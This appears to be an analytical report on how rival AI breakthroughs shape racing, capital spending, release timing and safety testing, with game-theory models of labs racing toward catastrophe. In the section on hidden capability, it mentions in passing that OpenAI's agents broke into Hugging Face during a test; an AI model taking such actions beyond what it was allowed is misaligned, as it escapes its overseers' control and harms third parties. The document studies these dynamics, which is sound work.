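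### A test for telling the surprises apart

News of a breakthrough was a capability surprise if even experts who had read the technical papers were surprised by what the system could do. If only other people were surprised, the system's popularity or cost probably explains the reaction better. This test has to be about abilities, because experts can misjudge a product's popularity as badly as anyone.

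ChatGPT is the clearest case of a breakthrough in adoption rather than capability. Meta's Yann LeCun called its techniques "not particularly innovative", according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models (Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*). The Decoder noted that professionals had been keener on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. LeCun had a reason to play down a competitor whose chatbot had succeeded where Meta's had failed, so John Schulman's account from inside OpenAI is better evidence. Schulman, who helped create ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at the company was very excited about it, because they had already trained the much stronger GPT-4. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chatbot liked it, but none raved. It then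 reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

Schulman thought people took to ChatGPT because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and made things up slightly less often. Users also taught one another how to get good results. So a small gain in ability may have made the product useful to millions of people, an effect that an expert comparing only the underlying techniques would have missed.

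The test has two weaknesses. Experts can claim afterwards that they saw something coming, so forecasts written beforehand, such as the CIA's estimates of when the Soviets could launch a satellite, are more reliable. Sometimes there is also no paper to read, as with the improvement in Gemini 3's pre-training.

### Classifying the episodes

| Episode | Main kind of surprise | What specialists had expected |
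|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Capability | A Soviet bomb, but most likely in 1953 |
| Sputnik 1, 1957 | Capability, for the public | A Soviet satellite, possibly within the year |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Adoption | The abilities, but not the number of users |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Cost, noticed by few | Falling costs, though perhaps not from a Chinese company |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Cost and adoption | Reasoning models like o1, but not one this cheap so soon |
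| Gemini 3, 2025 | Capability | Little further gain from pre-training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Capability | Better tools for finding software flaws, but not thousands of flaws in a few weeks |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Capability, with a smaller surprise over price | A Chinese model further behind the best American ones |

Sputnik is hard to classify because it barely surprised American officials, yet it can't have been an adoption surprise, since nobody used the satellite. It was a capability surprise for people who had not seen the intelligence estimates, including most of Congress, which controlled the funding.

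DeepSeek is harder to classify. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes the company's efficiency to several smaller advances rather than a single breakthrough. R1 was arguably a capability surprise too, since few Americans had expected a Chinese company to match o1 within months. But investors sold shares only after DeepSeek's app had become popular, so cost and adoption together fit the timing best.

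### What each surprise should lead people to do

An adoption surprise threatens revenue. If a company already has a similar system, releasing it is the quickest way to keep its customers. After a capability surprise, a company may have nothing comparable to release, so it should move researchers towards what the rival achieved. A cost surprise makes a leader less confident in its lead, because having more money or chips protects it less than it thought. It might then try to widen the gap or restrict the rival, and its investors might question its spending.

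Google's reaction to ChatGPT fits the prediction for adoption, although the threat to its revenue was still uncertain. In early 2023, Dexter Thillien of the Economist Intelligence Unit told O'Brien that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. Google launched Bard anyway, so the fear of losing customers was apparently enough to make it respond. Governments had no customers to lose, and most of those that reacted to ChatGPT looked for ways to regulate it.

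The prediction for capability fits 1949, when the Soviet test turned American nuclear research towards the hydrogen bomb. It fails for Gemini 3, after which OpenAI moved people to ChatGPT and away from agents, and probably released GPT-5.2 a few weeks early. That looks more like a response to an adoption surprise, since OpenAI had to worry about its customers as well as its research. Mythos Preview led officials and companies to restrict access to powerful models, because the ability was dangerous whichever company had it.

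Investors' confidence in Nvidia fell sharply after DeepSeek-R1, but its largest customers stayed confident and kept to their spending plans. OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model and showed them more of its reasoning, which again fits a response to a rival's surprising adoption better than a response to its surprisingly low costs. Meta's war rooms are closer to what the theory predicts.

The loss of confidence lasted longest in politics. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in autumn 2026 that many people were "still living in the DeepSeek shock", even though Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones in tests over the previous year. People in Washington told Qian that the United States would be more comfortable with slowing down if it were further ahead, but none had a clear idea of how far ahead it needed to be. If no lead feels large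 enough, a rival's unexpectedly cheap model can make a slowdown harder to agree on long after companies have stopped reacting to it.

A rival's popularity is therefore the best predictor of an early release. The evidence that a rival hurried a release is strongest for Bard and GPT-5.2, and in both cases the rival was gaining users quickly. This pattern is only rough, because sorting eight overlapping episodes after the fact can make a theory look better than it is. Capability surprises produced the widest range of responses, from the hydrogen bomb to the limited release of GPT-5.6.

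### Progress that outsiders cannot see

News that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself would most resemble a capability surprise, but it would mainly change beliefs about how fast the rival would advance. It would also resemble a cost surprise. If AI rather than extra computing power caused the speed-up, as METR concluded about Anthropic, a competitor could no longer judge its position by counting chips. It would not have to be an adoption surprise, because a model can do research inside a company with no product or users.

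Anthropic came close to this in 2026. Employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and twice as productive as they had felt with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, so they may be much too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear in the test scores only when METR included the unreleased models.

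Experts disagreed about whether METR's finding was news. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the technical document published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had included an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Most people had overlooked that document, though it contained much of the information.

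Rivals might learn of such progress through rumours, leaks or a company's own filings. Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks before it sold shares to the public. In an amended filing on 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It would meet that threshold if AI plausibly made its models improve twice as fast as the best rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In August, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had said it did not believe it had met the threshold. Chinese competitors could read about the new statement the next day on the technology site DoNews. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) added that Anthropic had not yet concluded that any current model had crossed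 the threshold.

METR published its report three days after the filing. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic had sped up, but much less about which methods had worked. They could still put more effort into automating research.

Executives' remarks are harder to interpret. In October Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, while Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT noted the contradiction in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.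 At the end of November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Competitors cannot tell whether the research sped up in the meantime or the executives were using a looser definition than the report.

### Why rivals might ignore the news

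People could not try Anthropic's acceleration as they had tried ChatGPT, so it might attract as little notice as the cost figure in the DeepSeek-V3 paper. A sceptic could also find good reasons to discount the evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Most of the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real research.

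Earlier claims had also been weak. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the subject. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed.

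Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, and rose 17% above their initial price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The rise could mean that investors ignored the danger, or equally that they took the news seriously and bought because they believed Anthropic was pulling ahead.

### Why rivals might exaggerate it

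When evidence is incomplete, fear could lead people to overestimate a rival, as it did during the missile gap. Qian argues that people anxious about losing to China overreact to selective evidence, mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. Qian is writing about Chinese AI in general, much of which outsiders can test, whereas they could test far less of a secret research programme.

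Even in a careful estimate, a modest uncertainty can become a huge one. Cotra asked how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if its models were improving twice as fast. Cotra assumed that half of the earlier progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra also assumed that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding improvements. Tripling the rate of software improvement with the same computing power would then take nine times as much work, because 3² = 9.

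On these assumptions, speeding up overall progress by a factor of m requires (2m − 1)² times as much work. METR's lowest speed-up figure, 1.1, requires 1.4 times as much work, the figure of 1.4 requires about 3 times as much, and the highest, 2.9, requires 23 times as much. A government could therefore take the same report to mean either that AI was a useful assistant or that it had replaced most of the research staff.

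Cotra settled on about 10 times, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find. She stressed that this was very uncertain and that she had not seen the unredacted report. Her figure is close to the employees' estimate of 12, but that is weak support because METR itself distrusts such surveys. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, moved its forecast forward by five months and cited METR's findings as its most important new evidence, according to The Business Times.

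Other frontier laboratories are probably the least likely to ignore such news, since they can compare it with how much AI is helping their own researchers. Governments mostly lack such data. They may pay little attention until a company releases something startling, then reread the old reports and assume the worst, much as investors did with DeepSeek.

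## Did these shocks speed up AI development?

AI development has sped up since 2022, but that doesn't show that any rival's breakthrough caused it. To measure a shock's effect, we would have to know how fast development would have gone without it, which nobody can observe. A release that follows a rival's can also be mistaken for a response to it. For example, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written within days of the events, describes o3-mini as OpenAI's response to R1, although Sam Altman had announced its approximate release date before R1 came out.

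### How researchers look for an effect

An event study compares what happened in a short period around a piece of news with what normally happens. It works well for share prices, which react within minutes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the fall in share prices in January 2025 with the fall after Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
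|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

After K3, investors mainly sold shares in other Chinese laboratories, which now faced a stronger competitor with similar prices. But Taboga does not claim that either model caused these changes. Companies were also reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had intensified again.

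Unrelated news is more likely to cancel out when a study covers more events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 release dates from five developers. For each date, it ranks American companies by how sensitive their share prices had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks, and finds that the most sensitive did better than the least sensitive around the releases. Investors took a week to notice R1, so the paper includes both the release on 20 January and the market's reaction on 27 January.

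Both studies measure what investors expected companies to earn. An event study of AI development would need a daily measure of research and would miss any response that took months.

Another method is to check whether progress speeds up after each shock compared with its earlier trend. But there have been only about five shocks since 2022: ChatGPT, R1, Gemini 3, Claude Mythos Preview and K3. If none had any effect, and progress was equally likely to be faster or slower after each, the chance of it being faster after all five would be 1 in 32. That result would be fair evidence of an effect. But the chance of it being faster after at least four would be 6 in 32, so a single exception would make the evidence unconvincing. The last three shocks also came within eight months, so any effects would overlap.

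Companies that expect a rival's breakthrough may speed up before it happens, so comparing their pace before and after it can understate its effect. Other events can also coincide with the news. Meta released its first Llama model three months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama.

The third method compares companies that the news affected with others that it did not. If A is the average outcome for the affected companies and U for the unaffected ones, the estimated effect is

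(A after − A before) − (U after − U before)

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes at Chinese companies affected by ChatGPT's release with changes at other companies in the same industry. The affected companies' talk about AI rose by 0.385 on the study's own scale, while their real investment in AI fell by 0.215 relative to the others. Many companies apparently reacted to ChatGPT by advertising AI rather than developing it. However, the comparison companies had heard of ChatGPT too, so the study can't measure ChatGPT's total effect. The problem is worse for frontier laboratories, since all of them knew about ChatGPT and R1 almost immediately.

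### Testing the shocks with a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index allows for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare models that took different tests. In a similar index for mathematics, described in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

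σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit more able has a 73% chance. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

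In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 still held the record at the start of 2024, with a score of 126.2. OpenAI's o1 raised it to 142.7 that December, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 155.1 a year later. The record rose 16.5 points in the year before R1 and 12.4 in the year after, about a quarter less.

The same calculation gives the following results for the other shocks. The ChatGPT figures come from an earlier edition, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which goes back to December 2021.

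| Shock | Rise in the record over the year before | Rise over the year after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 9.6 (from mid-December 2021) | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | 13.7 | 9.4 by 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 13.9 | 3.9 by 1 September 2026 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 15.0 | 0 by 1 September 2026 |

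The record rose more slowly after every shock than before it, even allowing for the last three periods being incomplete. Racing should produce the opposite, but the slower rise is not good evidence that the shocks slowed AI down, because scores for the early models are very uncertain and the index only covers models that outsiders could test. It therefore misses those that laboratories were holding back in summer 2026.

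The result for R1 also depends heavily on the timing of o1, which OpenAI released just under five weeks before R1. If OpenAI had waited another five weeks, the record would have risen by 10.5 points in the year before R1 and 18.4 in the year after. The same research would then seem to show that R1 sped up progress a great deal.

Any estimate of R1's effect also depends on which earlier trend we assume would have continued without it. Only two record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, came out before R1, which is too few to establish a trend for such models.

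| Assumed rise in the year after R1, had it not appeared | Apparent effect of R1 |
|---|---|
| 16.5 points, as in the year before | −4.1 points |
| 6 points, Epoch's yearly trend for models that do not reason | +6.4 points |
| 23 points, the yearly pace between o1-mini and o1 | −10.5 points |

A one-point gain on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. A rise of 12 points from a higher starting score might therefore be as great an advance as the earlier rise of 16.5 points.

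### When progress sped up

Epoch AI also searched for the date when progress sped up, without assuming that any particular event was responsible. It took the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met on that day, then chose the date with the smallest errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when Epoch estimates that progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

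The acceleration came sixteen months after ChatGPT and nine months before R1. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but even the end of that interval is five months before R1. So R1 can't have caused the acceleration, but ChatGPT could have, after a delay.

We shouldn't rely much on the exact April date. One of the records in that analysis was a score of 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May version of that model scores 127.2, and a version released in September 2024 scores 132.7. Moving that jump four months later might also change the April date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single start date.

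In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers during training. So the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

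By September 2026, Epoch AI had found that a straight line rising 14 points a year fit reasoning models' record scores since September 2024. R1, Gemini 3 and the announcement of Mythos Preview all came in that period, and none visibly changed the pace. A new way of training models explains the timing better than news about a rival does.

### Why the index could miss an effect

A laboratory that gets more money after a shock may need a year or more to turn it into a better model. It has to order chips, build or rent a data centre, run experiments, train the model and test it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, fifteen months after its announcement. The plan is for more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

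The figures after ChatGPT fit such a delay. GPT-4 accounts for the entire rise in the first year, and OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT came out. The record rose by 10.6 points in the second year. Part of that rise could have come from the money and staff that companies moved into AI in 2023, but it could equally have come from research they would have done anyway.

The arrival of reasoning models is also hard to interpret. If they had nothing to do with ChatGPT, they are a separate cause of progress, and crediting ChatGPT with their gains overstates its effect. But ChatGPT's subscribers helped pay for OpenAI's research, and competition may have made the company more willing to try a new method. In that case, ChatGPT sped up progress partly through reasoning models, and treating them as a separate cause understates its effect.

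R1 could also have helped other developers catch up without affecting the record. According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model has set a record since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. But DeepSeek gave away its model and method, which other developers could use. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that researchers who worked on language models became significantly more active after Meta released Llama's weights. This is probably the most direct evidence that a release can increase research, but access to a free model is a different cause from fear of a rival.

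The index shows little sign that R1 helped Chinese developers as a group catch up with the leaders. R1 scored 3 points below o1, and a year later the best Chinese model was 8.6 points below the best American one. Chinese developers might have been further behind without R1.

ChatGPT plausibly contributed to the faster technical progress from 2024 onwards, though we can't say how much. There is no good evidence that R1 or any later shock sped up progress at the frontier.

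### Capital spending

Companies' reported spending is easier to compare over time than points on an index. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
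| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% |

Spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT, even as Google and others rushed out products, then rose by more than half in 2024. Spending on data centres could reasonably lag by about a year, so ChatGPT probably increased it. Much of the increase may not have been a response to rivals, though. ChatGPT also showed that many people wanted to use AI, and a company with no competitors would have built data centres to serve them too.

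Microsoft and Meta had already announced spending plans for 2025 when Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, after R1's release. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year ending in June, and Meta announced $60 to $65 billion of capital spending on 24 January. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* describes the companies' plans as a dramatic increase. But companies prepare yearly budgets over months, so even the February figures may have owed little to R1.

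The four companies spent much more in 2025 than they had planned. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gave a projection of 41% growth, from $224 billion in 2024 to $315 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* found that spending grew 66%, from $251 billion to over $416 billion. The dollar figures are not directly comparable because Platformonomics includes equipment that companies obtain through certain leases. Growth of 41% would have brought Platformonomics' total to about $353 billion, roughly $63 billion less than the companies spent.

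R1 may have contributed to this even if it didn't make companies race, because people use more AI as it becomes cheaper. Taboga found that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. When Alphabet raised its spending plan that July, it said its cloud customers wanted more computing power.

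Spending also grew at much the same rate before and after the later shocks. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that five companies' combined spending had grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 at that rate. Spending in the first quarter of 2026, after Gemini 3, was still on this trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported that four of the companies spent more than $130 billion in that quarter. If Gemini 3 or R1 changed spending by a few per cent, the effect would be too small to see in these totals.

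Even a clear jump in spending would be weak evidence of faster research. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared companies by how exposed their share prices were to AI in September 2025. Over the next three quarters, companies one standard deviation more exposed increased their capital spending by about 9 percentage points more, with no significant difference in research spending. Frontier laboratories also use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Many new data centres serve customers or other companies.

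### Release dates and changes of leader

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, so no company overtook OpenAI in the first year after ChatGPT. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model led for only seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI often replaced its own model, so the race between companies was less tight than the number of changes suggests. In the September 2026 data, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times.

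R1 made almost no difference to these counts. Six models set a record in the year before it and seven in the year after, and the lead passed between companies four times in each year.

OpenAI released new versions more often after Gemini 3. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5, but from then until GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI released a new version every 48 days on average. However, a company can put a new number on a small improvement. OpenAI had also released several important models under other names in early 2025, so the 98-day gap makes the company look slower than it was. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster, and it allows for this in some of its calculations.

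Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after K3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 three days after that. Neither company could have developed a new model in that time. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to release when a rival advances, but finds no public evidence that they do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been ahead of K3 on Epoch's index since June, so Anthropic did not need a new model to regain the lead.

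News from rivals probably led Google to release Bard sooner and OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 sooner, but it is much less clear that such news generally shortens the time between model releases.

A rival's success can also affect whether a company releases its model openly. Habibi found that companies were less likely to do so when their model was far better than the best open one. Each 10-point lead on a 100-point test was associated with a probability of open release about 10 to 11 percentage points lower. R1 greatly reduced OpenAI's lead over open models, so OpenAI's decision to release open-weight models in 2025 fits this pattern.

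### Time spent on safety testing

AI labs do not regularly publish how long they test their models, so researchers lack a consistent record of testing times before and after a shock. The closest public measure is the time between the end of training and release, which was about seven months for GPT-4. Companies often keep the date training ended secret, and they may spend part of that time waiting for chips or a marketing campaign.

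In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The report is evidence of racing, but its sources described competition in general, so it doesn't show that R1 caused the change. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know which tests the company had dropped and whether the remaining ones still found the same problems.

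The evidence on safeguards therefore comes from individual cases and is strongest for Google's faster reviews in early 2023. It is unknown whether rival breakthroughs have shortened safety testing across the industry.

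## Models and experiments on racing when all could lose

Economists and political scientists have modeled when a rival's breakthrough would lead laboratories to cut safety testing. In these models, hurried work endangers every competitor, including careful ones.

### A close rival and the choice of precautions

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known of these models, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is how much they mind losing.

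Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would be worth s − Δ to the follower on average, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The leader is secure only if the follower prefers to lose, which requires

s ≤ Δ/e

If the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader that is 0.9 ahead can take 90% of the possible precautions, which leaves a 10% risk of disaster. If it is only 0.2 ahead, it can take 20% of them, and the risk rises to 80%. In this model, a follower that nearly catches up makes everyone much less safe, even if it never wins.

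Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge can also raise the risk. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and again e = 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number, and the average risk is 33%. If they also know each other's, the average risk is 42%. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it needs to cut to get ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut corners, because a small cut will rarely decide the race.

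Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager applied similar reasoning to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that states that learn their capabilities are evenly matched compete harder and take more risks, while those that learn they are far apart can relax. Similarly, in the example above, full knowledge brings the risk below 33% when the gap is more than two-thirds and raises it above 33% when the gap is smaller. In both models, news of a rival breakthrough that closes a gap therefore raises the risk.

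### When racing and pacing are each stable

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 model in which a small lead decides the race, but in the 2026 model both firms can lose everything.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and pausing removes the danger only when the threshold catches up. "Pacing" means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

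A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, advancing at a fraction g of racing speed, it grows at g(α − β). Each firm then gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the full rate β.

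These two costs are the dividing lines between the possible outcomes. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change on its own. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and a hazard that is the same everywhere above the threshold, the results are:

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
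| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable, and the dividing lines stay the same.

In the middle range, both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to race.

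Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. Pacing is also easier for more patient firms. But if capability is already far above the threshold when the firms consider slowing down, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much growth and facing danger for too long. The leader then keeps racing, even if it would have paced had the firms started at the threshold. A sudden jump in capability, such as self-improvement might produce, could therefore remove the incentive to pace just when the danger is greatest.

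The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Anyone who also cares about the people it would kill should be willing to pace at a lower hazard, so the first row of the table may be too pessimistic about real laboratories. But a laboratory that doubts the danger will act as if the hazard were lower than it is, which could make the row too optimistic.

### Why hidden capability makes pacing harder

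The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new AI model stays secret for a period L before its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly stops pacing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

If the hazard is too low, no amount of openness can sustain pacing, and if it is high enough, firms will pace however long models stay hidden. Between these levels, firms can sustain pacing only if models stay hidden for no longer than a certain limit. With a discount rate of 3 added to the example in the table, the limit is 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by 1. Firms that recognise the higher hazard can therefore sustain pacing with a delay about seven times as long.

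These units do not translate into months, so we can't use the model to judge whether Anthropic's practice of keeping finished models unreleased for months would be compatible with pacing. It also assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until deployment. Both assumptions are doubtful, since Anthropic's unreleased models were already speeding up its research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Useful hidden models give a firm more reason to cheat, and dangerous ones expose its rival to a risk the rival doesn't know about.

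### Transparency and trust

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) deals with the simpler decision of when to stop for good. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both have stopped. A firm that has stopped still earns money from the technology it already has.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would be content to stop if its rival did too, because it knows the rival will notice and follow. If the rival takes time to find out, it keeps advancing in the meantime, and the firm that stopped loses profits while remaining exposed to the danger.

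In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, firms that kept racing would suffer a disaster after one unit of time on average. If they need more than 15 units on average to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If they learn sooner, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still rather stop second, so they may race somewhat too far, but less so the faster they learn that a rival has stopped. Because the limit is 15 times the expected time to disaster, two firms need little transparency if each is sure the other will act sensibly.

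They need much more if either might be facing a rival that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it could also be a laboratory whose leaders do not believe in the danger. If each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, the example has the following results for two firms that are in fact both willing:

| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | Outcome |
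|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Both race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, and the chance that both race forever has an upper limit |

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped therefore makes firms less likely to stop at first, then more likely as news gets faster still. When news is slow, a firm that keeps going until it sees its rival stop runs a long and unnecessary risk, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. Faster news makes waiting for proof less risky, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is fast enough that a willing rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, the chance that both race forever could be as high as 30% in this example, though more trust would lower that limit.

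The result assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger instead lasted as long as the technology existed, firms would respond only to how fast the danger was growing. A severe but steady danger would not stop them, since they would face it even if they stopped. It would also leave them less future profit to protect, which would make them more willing to take further risks.

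### When information about a rival helps

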